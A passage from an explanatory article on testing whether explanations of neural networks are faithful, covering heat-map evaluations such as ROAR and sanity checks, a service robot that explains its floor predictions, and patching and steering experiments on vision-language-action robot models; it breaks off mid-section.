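2. In each picture, replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels, from 10% to 90%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the damaged training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the damaged test pictures. A large drop means that the map found pixels that carried information.

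Hooker and colleagues showed the difference retraining makes using artificial data with 16 features, only four of which predicted the label. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first, and removed them in that order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy held until they had removed 75% of the features and began removing the useful ones.

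They then applied ROAR to three collections of photographs, training five networks for each setting. They compared the maps with random rankings and with a simple edge filter, neither of which depends on the network. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as it passes them back through the network, all did worse than random and no better than the edge filter. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of 15 noisy copies of a picture, did not improve the results. Squaring those maps before averaging them, or taking their variance (a method called VarGrad), beat the random ranking by a wide margin on all three collections. The experiment did not include Grad-CAM or LIME.

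Besides the computing time it takes, ROAR has the drawback that the network it tests is no longer the one that produced the map. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a drop in accuracy very likely means the removed pixels were informative to the original network too. They also concede that accuracy may stay high because the same information is available elsewhere in the picture.

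That concession is serious for a robot. Suppose a detector recognises lemons only by their bowl, and a heat map correctly marks the bowl. ROAR erases the bowl from every picture and trains a new detector, which learns to recognise the fruit instead. Accuracy stays high, so the correct map gets a bad score. A map that marked both fruit and bowl would score better, even though the original detector never used the fruit. ROAR measures which parts of the images contain information about the labels, but a network may use only some of that information.

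*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves that this weakness exists. Its example is a picture of two pixels, each randomly black or white, with a label that depends only on the first. Half of the explanations correctly report that a network relies on the first pixel, and half correctly report that it relies on the second. Deleting the reported pixel therefore destroys the label information only half the time. A fixed explanation that always marks the first pixel contains no information about any network, yet it gets a better ROAR score because the deleted pixel is always the informative one.

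The same happens with real pictures. Song and colleagues compared the scores of heat maps before and after blurring, which cannot add information about the network. They tested three datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of deletion. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved 78 of 81 scores under ROAD, a later variant that fills in the deleted areas more carefully, although some differences were small.

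The shape of the holes probably explains much of this. Song and colleagues deleted half of each bird photograph and retrained networks on the result. Accuracy was 71% when the deleted pixels were scattered at random, but 28% when they formed a single random rectangle. Networks can fill in scattered gaps from neighbouring pixels but cannot recover a missing head. Grad-CAM has an advantage here because its stretched grid marks connected patches rather than scattered pixels. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that Grad-CAM slightly outscored the paper's proposed method, and that smoothing the proposed method's maps closed the gap.

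### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested heat maps without making holes in pictures. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, they reasoned that if a heat map describes what a network has learned, destroying the learning should change the map. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps at each stage with the original. In a separate check, they shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a shirt might be labelled "shoe", and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network could only guess on new pictures, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained network.

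When the model's weights were randomised, the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, so these methods passed the test. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's output by a Grad-CAM map, failed because their maps hardly changed. Adebayo and colleagues compare the failed methods' maps to the output of an edge detector, which can outline a bird without any training on birds. This result is damaging because crisp outlines make a heat map look convincing.

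The results for Integrated Gradients depended on the measure of similarity. After randomisation, the signs of the scores no longer matched the originals, so a measure that included signs fell to zero almost at once. But the strong scores stayed in much the same places, and a person could still make out the bird. Grad-CAM passed, but on one measure of visual structure, its maps for scrambled versions of a large network stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

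A method can also fail the check for the wrong reason. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the pictures and the task. It used pictures containing two objects, such as a digit and a geometric shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. A good map should mark a different object in the same picture for each network. Guided backpropagation passed this version. When a picture contains only one object, the method may outline it for both a trained network and a scrambled one, and that outline may still be correct for the trained network.

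Passing the check does not show that a method's maps are correct. A program that turned a network's weights into meaningless patterns would pass, because new weights would give new patterns. The check can only rule out methods whose maps don't depend on the network. It is still worth running on a robot's own network, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapts both versions of it to object detectors, the kind of network that could not find NICO's lemon.

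### Scenes with a known answer

The two-object pictures are one example of tests in which researchers plant the evidence. Real photographs have no record of which pixels a network used, so researchers make scenes in which only certain parts can determine the answer. CLEVR-XAI uses questions about computer-generated scenes of simple solids, and each question sets which objects matter. FunnyBirds uses computer-generated birds, so researchers can remove a body part, such as a beak, and redraw the picture without leaving a hole. This avoids the objection that led to ROAR, and it doesn't require training a new network.

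Even when designers know which features determine the correct answer, a network may rely on others. If every bird with a red beak also has a long tail, a network could use the tail alone, and a map that marked only the beak would be wrong. Designers can reduce this risk by varying each part independently, but that makes the scenes less like a real kitchen, where lemons tend to be in fruit bowls and mugs on shelves. A method that finds the right solid on an empty grey floor has not been tested on the correlations that mislead robots.

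CLEVR-XAI and FunnyBirds also leave out many of the networks that a robot might use now. According to a comparison of benchmarks by Nishankar and colleagues, CLEVR-XAI covers only convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the picture. FunnyBirds adds the original vision transformer but none of the later designs.

### What recent evaluations found

Vision transformers, which now dominate computer vision, split a picture into patches and use attention to share information between them. Nishankar and colleagues tested whether results from convolutional networks also hold for vision transformers. They ran 13 attribution methods on one convolutional network and seven transformers or hybrids, using the same 1,000 photographs.

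Their main measure of faithfulness, Faithfulness Correlation, hides random sets of pixels and measures how closely the resulting drop in the network's output matches the total the heat map gives those pixels. A perfect match would score 1. Every average score was between −0.072 and 0.085, while scores for single pictures typically varied by more than 0.2. The methods' scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.57).

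This could mean that all 13 methods are equally unfaithful, or that the test hid too little of each picture to tell them apart. Each run hid 224 values in a picture of more than 50,000 pixels, which is less than half a percent, and a modern network may hardly react to that. Nishankar and colleagues used the software's default of 224 and cut the number of runs from 100 to 20 to save time. They limit their conclusion to these settings. A related measure, which hides pixels in order of importance, separated the methods slightly better, but Grad-CAM scored 0.229 on the convolutional network and −0.093 on one of the transformers.

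They also measured whether the maps landed on the labelled object. The Pointing Game checks only whether the highest point of the map lies inside a box around the object. A stricter measure takes the share of the map's total that falls within the object's exact outline. Grad-CAM's results on four of the networks were as follows:

| Network | Type | Highest point in box | Share of map on object |
|---|---|---|---|
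| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | original transformer | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Swin-B | attention within small windows | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | linear attention | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Random map | | 0.61 | 0.18 |

The perfect score on Swin-B is weaker evidence than it seems, because the boxes cover about 59% of the average picture. Measured against the object's exact outline, half of the Swin-B map fell outside the object. On EfficientViT-B2, which uses a form of attention that needs less computation, the map's highest point landed in the box less often than a random point would.

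The methods' rankings also changed from network to network. In the Pointing Game, the average correlation between two networks' rankings was 0.35, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A robot builder therefore cannot pick a method from a published ranking unless the ranking came from tests on a similar network.

Nishankar and colleagues still consider Grad-CAM a low-compute and generally reliable default for transformers, except those with linear attention. They base that advice mostly on how well the maps locate objects, which is different from how faithfully they show what the model used. If a detector recognises a lemon by the bowl it sits in, a faithful map will highlight the bowl instead of the lemon and score worse.

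Their stability results matter for a robot whose camera moves. Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, divides by a quantity that can come close to zero when every patch attends to every other. On ViT-B/16, small changes to the input changed its maps by 17.2 on average, compared with 0.19 on ResNet-50. A few extreme pictures accounted for most of the ViT-B/16 average. In a rerun on 100 pictures, the median change was 2.0 and the largest was 523. On another transformer, the method produced no defined map for 78 of the 100 pictures.

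Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, compared 14 methods on ten networks and found no existing method reliable on all families of transformer. Faithfulness Correlation was again no better than noise. They attribute this to the networks' robustness, since hiding an important region often doesn't change the prediction. They also showed that a fixed blob in the middle of the image, which used no information from the network or the picture, reached the top score in the Pointing Game on pictures with large central objects.

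The two studies share several authors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They also disagree about why Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT. *HiLRP* says it fails because the model has no final feature map with a spatial layout. *Does Explainability Transfer?*, which supports its explanation with a measurement, reports that the model does have such a map, with 7 by 7 cells, but that its values are too evenly spread for Grad-CAM to locate the object.

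*HiLRP* also proposes a method that passes the class score back through the network and keeps the total the same at each layer. When older methods of this kind are extended to newer transformers, the total can vanish or grow several times over, even though the map still looks right and highlights the object. Keeping the total constant fixes this fault, but the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues implies that it does not guarantee a faithful explanation. The new method was also designed to keep the total constant, so its success on that criterion is unsurprising.

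Deletion scores do distinguish between explanation methods on transformers. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) blanked out the 196 patches of a picture one by one, once starting with the most important and once with the least important, then subtracted the area under one resulting curve from the area under the other. On ImageNet, its own method, BiCAM, scored 0.382, ahead of 0.369 for a rival called AGCAM and 0.269 for attention rollout, which traces attention weights through the layers. However, AGCAM did slightly better than BiCAM when the most important patches went first, with an area of 0.161 against 0.165 (lower is better), so using only that half of the test would have ranked AGCAM above BiCAM.

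Such disagreement is common. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) shows that ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion rank the same methods differently. It also reports that Poppi and colleagues made a deliberately absurd attribution, Fake-CAM, which could outperform leading methods on existing measures. They then proposed a new measure that gives Fake-CAM a poor score, but this doesn't show that the measure would detect other absurd attributions.

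Different scores for explanations in words can also give conflicting results. Ambsdorf adapted comprehensiveness and sufficiency to sentences about pictures, and added a score that compares the parts of the input that influenced an answer with the parts that influenced its explanation. A high result on one score did not necessarily come with a high result on another. He also removed redundant inputs from e-UG's explaining module, expecting the module to rely more on what the answering module had computed and the comparison score to rise. On one dataset, the score rose for the text input but not for the image. On another, it rose for neither. Without knowing how faithful the explanations actually were, one cannot tell whether the change failed to make the model more faithful or the score failed to detect the improvement.

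Researchers have responded by combining tests. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) directly optimises the areas under the insertion and deletion curves. A method optimised for a score will naturally do well on it, so the study also compares its maps with those from a network with random weights, and measures how its results change with what replaces the removed parts of the image. These checks are a sensible minimum for anyone who reports a deletion score. They can rule out bad methods, but the 2025 and 2026 evaluations give no grounds for calling any one method faithful across all networks.

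### The robot that explained which floor it was on

Researchers have run few of these tests on robots that explain themselves aloud. CoBot, a service robot at Carnegie Mellon University, is an early and unusually complete example of such a robot. It took the lift between floors, and when it got out, a convolutional network predicted from a camera image which floor it had reached. Selvaraj, Veloso and Rosenthal (2018), in *Classifier Labels as Language Grounding for Explanations*, made the robot explain that prediction in a sentence. One explanation began "I am in floor 3, because I see pot at left top" and went on to give the positions of two chairs and another piece of furniture.

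The sentence came from a chain of steps:

1. A gradient map scored each pixel by how much the floor's probability responded to it. Selvaraj and colleagues thickened the bright spots and kept the top half of the pixels.
2. A separate object detector, YOLO9000, named the objects in the picture. The program kept those that overlapped sufficiently with the important pixels, and discarded labels that were too vague or implausible for a corridor.
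3. The program then kept only objects that also appeared in its list for that floor, which it had compiled from five earlier photographs.
4. A template turned the remaining names and positions into a sentence.

The floor classifier learned from three photographs of each of six floors and correctly labelled all the test photographs, five per floor. The test photographs came from the same spot at a similar time of day, so the task was easy.

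Selvaraj and colleagues also found that the listed objects were mostly enough to tell the floors apart, except on two nearly bare floors. The detector found no objects in the training photographs of floor 2, or in two photographs of floor 7 that showed little more than a brown wall. In some pictures it labelled a wall "electric refrigerator". Selvaraj and colleagues describe the explanations as accurate and concise. They checked whether the sentence fits the floor, but a visitor who had never seen the classifier could write a sentence that fits. They report no test of whether the named objects produced the classifier's decision.

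Each step gives a reason to doubt that they did. The map comes from plain gradients, which pass the randomisation check but did worse than random under ROAR. Thickening the spots makes the map smoother without adding information about the network. The program keeps half of all pixels, so a randomly placed object would have about half its area among them on average. The required overlap is unclear, because the paper gives it as 0.5% of the object's box in one place and half in another. At 0.5%, almost any object would qualify.

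The object names also come from a different network, YOLO9000, which may detect a chair where the floor classifier responded to the edge of a carpet behind it. The comparison with the floor's usual objects then removes surprising causes. If a visitor's plant had influenced the classifier, the sentence would omit it, because plants are not typical of that corridor. Selvaraj and colleagues chose this filter to reduce confusion for listeners, which makes the explanation more plausible but possibly less faithful. *Verbalization of Service Robot Experience as Explanations in Language* (Selvaraj, 2017), an earlier thesis on the same robot, mentions measures of how important different image regions are to a classification. Those could test the heat map, but not the filtered sentence.

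When an explanation describes a scene classifier through named objects, its predictions can differ measurably from the classifier's. In *UFO*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) explained such a classifier with 16 concepts, such as "bed" and "pillow", and measured the distance between the two sets of predictions. With 16 broad types of scene, the distance was 1.26 when each concept could take any value, 2.54 when it was a probability and 2.95 when it was simply present or absent. CoBot's sentences also treat concepts as present or absent. When the classifier only distinguished indoor from outdoor scenes, probabilities gave the largest distance. The measure covers only agreement in outputs.

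CoBot would allow a better test than most image benchmarks do, because someone could carry the pot and the chairs out of the corridor and let the robot take another photograph. The new picture would have no holes and would look like an ordinary corridor, so the original network could classify it without retraining. The tester would have to remove all the objects named in the explanation at once, in case any one of them was enough to identify the floor, and on another run would move unnamed objects of similar size for comparison. If the robot still reported floor 3 without the pot and chairs, but changed its answer when someone took down a notice board, the pot and chairs would not have been the reason for its answer.

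## Testing what a robot takes from an instruction

A robot that says "I fetched the mug because you said mug" is claiming that the word caused its action, which is false if it would have fetched the mug without the word. This can easily happen, because engineers usually adapt a VLA to its job by training it on demonstrations of a limited set of tasks. If a table with a mug on it always came with the instruction to fetch the mug, the VLA can identify the task from the camera image alone.

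The simplest check is to change the instruction but not the scene, and see whether the robot acts differently. Researchers have done this in simulation, and have also traced the effect of the words inside the robot's neural network.

### Changing the words or the table

Much of this work uses LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm does tabletop tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. It has four sets of ten tasks. In the Object set, the robot handles a different object in each task, and the scene gives strong clues about which object to handle. In the Goal set, all ten tasks share a scene, so the robot needs the instruction to tell which task to do. The Spatial set concerns the positions of objects relative to each other, and LIBERO-10 contains longer tasks.

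VLAs trained on LIBERO demonstrations complete more than 90% of the tasks, but small changes to the tasks can make them fail. LIBERO-PRO, a 2025 benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, alters the instructions and the positions of objects. According to *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, OpenVLA and a model called π0 had no successes when the objects were moved slightly. The success rate of π0's successor, π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, fell from 92–98% to 8–38%. Giving an instruction for a task outside the training data reduced success to about zero in every set of tasks. LIBERO-Plus, by Fei and colleagues, also found that small changes caused sharp drops in success.

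These failures cast doubt on the high scores, but they don't show how the instruction affected what the robot did. A robot that understood every word could still miss a can that had moved. Zero success on an unfamiliar task is also ambiguous, because the robot may have ignored the new instruction and repeated an old task, or tried the new one and failed.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* tested the instruction's effect more directly by deleting the text while keeping the scene fixed. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each of four VLAs completed the task.

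| Network | Object set, correct instruction | Object set, empty | Goal set, correct instruction | Goal set, empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0 | 31.6 | 92.6 | 5.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 12.0 |
| X-VLA | 100 | 60.0 | 94.0 | 10.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0 | 70.0 | 97.0 | 0 |

OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements instead of tokens. In the Object set, it succeeded almost as often without an instruction as with one, so "because you said soup" would be a poor explanation of what it did. In the Goal set, its success rate fell from 98% to 12% without the instruction, so there the instruction did determine which task it carried out. A robot using this network that always gave the instruction as its reason would therefore explain its behaviour correctly in the Goal set but not in the Object set. All four networks depended more on the instruction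 when the scene alone did not determine the goal.

A fifth network, SmolVLA, succeeded in 89.2% of episodes in the Object set with an instruction and in none of 500 without one. It also completed 11 of 12 episodes with the real instruction, but failed all 12 with an empty instruction, all 12 with a one-token instruction and all 12 with an irrelevant one. These failures may have little to do with what the words mean. The network may fail without an instruction only because an empty instruction, like a photograph with grey holes, is unlike its training data. A version of SmolVLA trained on another benchmark, MetaWorld, succeeded in 82% of episodes on easy tasks without an instruction, compared with 85% with one.

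Replacing the instruction with a wrong one avoids some of this problem because the replacement still looks like an instruction. When the text named the wrong object, GR00T N1.5 still completed the original task in 50% of episodes in the Object set, but never in the Goal set. X-VLA did so in 60–90% of episodes in the Object set and 4–10% in the Goal set.

π0.5 also handled negation badly. Told not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 episodes, slightly more often than when the instruction was to do it. The words of the order may have helped to trigger the movement, but "because you told me to" would be the opposite of the truth.

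The researchers also swapped object names and measured where π0.5's gripper ended up. The name had no statistically significant effect on the final position in the Object, Goal or Spatial sets. Their conclusion that π0.5 needs an object name to start moving but does not use it to decide where to go is too strong. In the Goal set, π0.5 completed more than 90% of tasks in a shared scene, so it must have used something in the instruction to tell the tasks apart. The verb or the destination may have been enough when the object's name was wrong. The Spatial test had only 60 episodes, and the name accounted for about 17% of the variation in position there, so the non-significant result is weak evidence that the name had no effect.

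These numbers warrant caution for other reasons too. For π0.5 and SmolVLA, all 50 episodes of a task started from the same layout, so 500 episodes covered only ten layouts. The researchers also describe their altered instructions as very basic and suggest testing sentences that involve several objects, such as a request to put the red cup behind the blue bowl.

### When the description fits several objects

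Sometimes several objects in the scene fit the user's description. If a robot picks one and cites only the user's words as its reason, its explanation is incomplete, because those words also fit the other objects. It would do better to ask the user, and an explanation method can help it decide what to ask about.

Doğan, Torre and Leite (2022), in *Asking Follow-Up Clarifications to Resolve Ambiguities in Human-Robot Conversation*, put such a method on a robot. Doğan, Melsión and Leite (2023), in *Leveraging explainability for understanding object descriptions in ambiguous 3D environments*, describe how it works:

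1. An image-captioning network, which normally writes descriptions of pictures, receives the camera image and the user's phrase as if the phrase were its caption.
2. Grad-CAM finds the parts of the image that make the phrase more probable.
3. A clustering algorithm groups the bright pixels by position and colour.
4. The program draws a box around each group and ranks the boxes by brightness.

In one photograph, a person's description matched two small white fish, and the top box covered parts of both. Doğan and colleagues suggest that the robot could ask whether the user means the fish on the left or the one on the right, without asking them to repeat the whole request.

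They compared the method with MAttNet, which first detects objects and then picks the one that best fits the phrase. The test used 25 photographs and 250 descriptions from online workers. Overall, the methods did not differ significantly. MAttNet did better on simple scenes with common objects, while the heat maps did better on cluttered scenes with unusual objects, such as artichokes and papayas, which a detector may not recognise. People often described these objects by colour, shape or position, and the captioning network could use those words. But even on the cluttered scenes, the most common outcome for both methods was that none of the first three boxes matched the right object.

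A second version also used a depth image and kept only the areas that were bright in both maps. In a separate set of 70 scenes, it found the right object more often. The improvement was clearest for phrases such as "the chair in front of the fridge", where the nearest object in the flat picture can be the wrong one.

These experiments tested whether the boxes marked what the person meant, not whether the heat map correctly described the captioning network. But the map is more than a post-hoc explanation of the robot's question, because the program computes the candidates from it. The robot could truthfully say "I asked about these two fish because both areas were bright" even if Grad-CAM misrepresented how the captioning network worked.

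### Copying values between two runs

Altering the instruction shows whether the words change the behaviour, but not where in the network they have their effect. Activation patching can locate it. Suppose a robot has learned to move to the left plate when told "left". The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the network with "left" and save its internal values.
2. Run it on the same camera image with "right".
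3. Repeat the run with "right", but overwrite the values at one layer with those saved from the run with "left".
4. Measure how much this changes the output.

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, write the effect of a layer as

effect = M(altered run with the layer's original values) − M(altered run)

where *M* is an error score. In their study, it measures how far the network's prediction is from a recorded demonstration. If restoring a layer's original values brings the prediction closer to the demonstration, the effect is negative.

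Each layer and position needs its own run, which is expensive in a large network. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes how steeply the error changes with each internal value:

effect ≈ (original value − altered value) × slope of M in the altered run

Attribution patching can be inaccurate because it assumes that the error changes linearly with the internal value. In an invented example, an internal value *a* is +1 for "left" and −1 for "right", the arm moves by *a*, and the demonstration moved by +1. If *M* is the squared error, the altered run, where *a* = −1, has an error of (−1 − 1)² = 4. Restoring *a* to +1 reduces the error to 0, so the true effect is −4. Attribution patching multiplies the slope at *a* = −1, which is −4, by the change in *a*, which is 2. Its estimate is −8, which has the right sign but is twice the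 true size.

Now suppose the arm moves by +1 whenever *a* is positive and by −1 whenever it is negative. The true effect is still −4. But a slight change to *a* near −1 doesn't change the arm's movement, so the slope is 0 and attribution patching estimates no effect. The method can therefore miss the effect of a word that the network uses as a switch.

### Replaying one task in another scene

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* extended activation patching from single runs to whole episodes. The researchers recorded a VLA's internal values while it completed task A. They then gave it task B in a different scene and overwrote its values with the recorded ones at every time step. They reasoned that the robot should adapt task A to the new scene if the values represented the idea of the task, but repeat the original movement if they represented a movement to a fixed place. The study's experiments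 included more than 420,000 episodes in total.

π0.5 has two parts. A vision-language model processes the image and instruction, and a smaller network called the action expert generates the movements. The researchers overwrote layers 16 and 17 of the action expert. To judge the result, they calculated

Δ = similarity to A's movement − similarity to B's movement

where similarity is the cosine between two action vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. They left out near-ties, with Δ between −0.05 and 0.05. π0.5 followed the recorded movement in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes and completed the task in front of it in only 2.6%.

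Results for the other VLAs depend heavily on the near-ties:

| Network | Episodes | Followed A, near-ties left out | Followed A, near-ties included |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 52.8% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7% |

For X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, the last column uses the gripper's velocity instead of the action vector, and somewhat fewer episodes. On the action vector, X-VLA's figure with near-ties included is 39.5%. X-VLA's 99.8% excludes 60% of the time steps, so only π0.5 shows near-total replay on every measure.

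The measure is also lenient. In a smaller test on π0.5, 87% of episodes still counted as following the recording after the researchers shuffled its time steps. By a stricter measure, which compares the gripper's whole path, π0.5 was closer to task A in 91% of episodes in the Goal set and 86% in the Spatial set, but only 46% in LIBERO-10. The researchers attribute the last figure to differences in episode length.

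They then repeated the experiment on a physical UR10e robot arm, with π0.5 trained on seven tabletop tasks. They told the arm to put a soft toy in a bowl but injected values recorded while it stacked blocks, and it went for the blocks in all 26 trials. When they swapped the two tasks, it went for the toy in 18 of 26. The arm did the wrong task in none of 49 trials without injection and in one of 48 with random values of the same size.

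In a further test, the researchers moved the object 10–15 cm from its recorded position. In all 50 trials with injection, the arm went to the old position and closed its gripper there, either on the wrong block, if one was in the way, or on nothing.

The researchers interpret these results as evidence that the network selects a stored movement tied to coordinates in the workspace. But the injection may have made replay almost inevitable. Layer 17 is the last of the action expert's 18 layers, which are numbered from 0. Overwriting its output wherever the network computes the movement leaves the new scene almost no way to affect the arm. A network that located the object afresh at every step in its earlier layers would replay the recording just as faithfully. The comparison with random values shows that the recorded values carry a specific movement, but not how the network normally produces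 it.

The physical arm's behaviour gives a reason to doubt the stronger claim. Without injection, the arm went to the object's new position, so it was evidently using the camera to find the object, at least over those distances. The LIBERO-PRO results and ordinary episodes in simulation are better evidence for dependence on fixed positions. On one task, π0.5 failed in all 25 episodes of one group of layouts but succeeded in 23 and 20 of 25 episodes in the neighbouring groups.

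Injection into different parts of a network is more informative. In SmolVLA, overwriting the action expert made the arm follow the recording in 78.6% of episodes, compared with 25.6% for the vision-language part. The arm reached for the wrong place when the expert was overwritten, and stalled when the vision-language part was. The researchers suggest using this pattern to diagnose other failures, attributing a confident reach to the wrong place to the expert and stalling to the vision-language part. They derived the rule from networks they had deliberately disrupted, and it has not yet been shown to work on a robot that has simply misunderstood an instruction.

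### Putting a missing instruction back

In the same study, the researchers also tested more directly whether the words cause the choice of task. They replaced each instruction with meaningless function words of the same length, so that the network could not tell what to do. They then edited the internal values at those words' positions in one layer of the vision-language part, using values recorded with the real instruction. For π0.5 and SmolVLA, the table shows the results of replacing the values outright. For the other models, it shows the results of adding the average difference between the values for the real instruction and those for the filler.

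| Condition | π0.5 | SmolVLA | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real instruction | 139/150 | 46/50 | 86/90 | 91/100 | 30/30 |
| Filler words | 12/150 | 0/50 | 2/90 | 3/100 | 6/30 |
| Filler words with edit | 137/150 | 44/50 | 50/90 | 93/100 | 8/30 |
| Filler words with random edit | 6/150 | 0/150 | 3/90 | 10/100 | 6/30 |

The edit restored much or all of the lost performance in four of the five VLAs, while an edit taken from another task did not. OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate vision-language part, hardly responded to the edit. In π0.5, adding a single direction to the values in layer 2 was enough for 113 of 150 episodes. A pilot test found no effect in layers 9 and 13, so the network seems to read the instruction in its early layers.

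This is good evidence that the content of the instruction causes the choice of task in the Goal set, where most of these tests took place. It supports an explanation such as "I opened the drawer because you asked me to", at least for tasks the network was trained on. However, the edit supplied content that a meaningless instruction lacked, and the researchers did not test whether it could override a real instruction for a different task.

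Without an intervention of this kind, it is easy to mistake information a network contains for information it uses. The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal values, to recognise which type of instruction each VLA had received. The probes were more than 99% accurate on the late layers, even in networks whose behaviour hardly changed with the instruction. An explanation based on such a probe could be right that the word "soup" was present inside the robot but wrong that the word had made it pick up the soup.

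In π0.5's action expert, researchers identified 20 of the 1,024 values in layer 17 that together distinguished four tasks with 72% accuracy. When they copied just those 20 values from one task into another, the robot mostly carried on with its original task, so the values that helped an observer identify the task were not enough to change it.

### Reversed directions and absent objects

Wulff and Cangelosi used both kinds of patching to compare different changes of wording. They studied π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a later version of GR00T, on 10,000 time steps from recorded LIBERO-10 demonstrations. They altered the instructions in five ways:

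- A synonym replaced a noun or verb.
- A more general word replaced it, such as "fruit" for "apple".
- A direction changed to its opposite, such as "left" to "right".
- The name of something absent from the scene replaced an object's name.
- An empty text replaced the whole instruction.

Both networks generate movements by flow matching, which starts with random numbers and gradually turns them into an action. During training, the network sees a mixture of random numbers *x*₀ and a recorded movement *x*₁,

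xₜ = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁

and learns to predict the difference *x*₁ − *x*₀, which points from the noise to the movement. The error score *M* is the squared distance between that prediction and the correct difference. Wulff and Cangelosi measured how the output of the attention step in each layer of the action expert affected this score.

Reversing directions had the largest estimated effects in the early layers of both networks. Naming an absent object had little effect, and in GR00T N1.7 it made almost the same difference as using a synonym. Changing nouns affected GR00T N1.7 more than changing verbs did, whereas π0.5 was affected slightly more by changes to verbs.

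Whether a robot should respond differently when its instruction changes depends on the change. It should do the same thing for the synonyms "cup" and "mug". But if it is asked for a banana when there is none on the table, it should not carry on as if asked for the mug. If it does, its claim to have acted because of the named object cannot be right.

The size of an internal change was also a poor guide to its effect on the movement, so using it to judge a word's importance can be misleading. In GR00T N1.7, reversing a direction in the instruction changed the internal values relatively little but had some of the largest effects on the predicted action. Wulff and Cangelosi hypothesise that the network may represent "left" and "right" similarly because the words occur in similar contexts.

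Next they compared attribution patching with activation patching on selected layers. The two methods' results correlated strongly on GR00T N1.7 (r = 0.946), but on π0.5 the correlation was 0.089, indistinguishable from zero. The disagreement was worst for reversed directions. In layers 2, 3, 5 and 14, attribution patching estimated effects between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while activation patching measured effects between about −0.05 and −0.35. Wulff and Cangelosi suspect a threshold or saturation effect, like the switch in the example above.

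The more exact test thus supports the finding that π0.5 reacts strongly to directions, but not a map of its important layers based on attribution patching. Even where the methods agree, the signs of the effects are hard to interpret. By the formula, a layer that carries useful information should have a negative effect, because restoring it reduces the error. Yet Wulff and Cangelosi treat negative values in the last layers as surprising, and suggest that later parts of the network compensate for the altered instruction. It is safer to rely on the sizes of the effects than on this explanation of their signs.

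Wulff and Cangelosi stress that their results show whether language influences the action, not whether the network interprets it correctly. They always compared the prediction with the original demonstration, even after reversing the instruction. If the demonstrator moved the gripper 5 cm to the left and the altered instruction called for moving it 5 cm to the right, a robot that followed the instruction would end up 10 cm from the demonstrated position. A robot that misinterpreted the instruction and moved 15 cm to the left would get the same error, although the explanation "I moved right because you said right" would be true only of the first robot.

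### Whether the two studies agree

Wulff and Cangelosi consider their results consistent with those of *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, although they say it found that trained VLAs effectively rely on vision alone. The results in the Goal set show that this is not true in general. The studies do agree about object names. In one, π0.5 reacted weakly to absent objects, and in the other it moved to much the same places after a name was changed. Because the studies used different methods, their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone.

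Directions are harder to compare, because the injection study did not report a test in which it reversed them. One study also recorded whether the robot finished the task, while the other examined predictions for single moments in recorded demonstrations, so the robot never had to deal with the consequences of its own movements. An altered word might shift a prediction by a few millimetres without changing the outcome, because the robot uses the camera image to correct its arm. But the shift could also build up over successive movements until the arm missed its target.

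A robot can therefore show a strong internal reaction and still finish the task. In LIBERO-10, the set of tasks that Wulff and Cangelosi used, π0.5 succeeded in 86.4% of episodes with an instruction and 56.6% without one, so the robot could often do without the instruction. Researchers still need to test whether, with a plate on each side of the table, the robot reaches the other plate when the instruction changes from left to right. Wulff and Cangelosi propose letting the robot act, or comparing its predictions with the movement that the changed instruction requires.

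### Steering a robot with its own features

Another way to test whether a network connects words with movements is to activate the meaning of a word inside it and leave the instruction alone. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, did this with OpenVLA and π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs movements as tokens. They worked on the feed-forward step, a calculation in each layer that adds up a fixed set of vectors:

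output = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · wᵢ

The input *x* determines the weights *fᵢ* but does not change the vectors *wᵢ*. Comparing each vector with the network's vocabulary shows which words it makes most probable. If several of those words share a meaning, such as "slow", the vector gets that label. Häon and colleagues grouped vectors with similar labels, set their weights to a fixed number and let the network continue.

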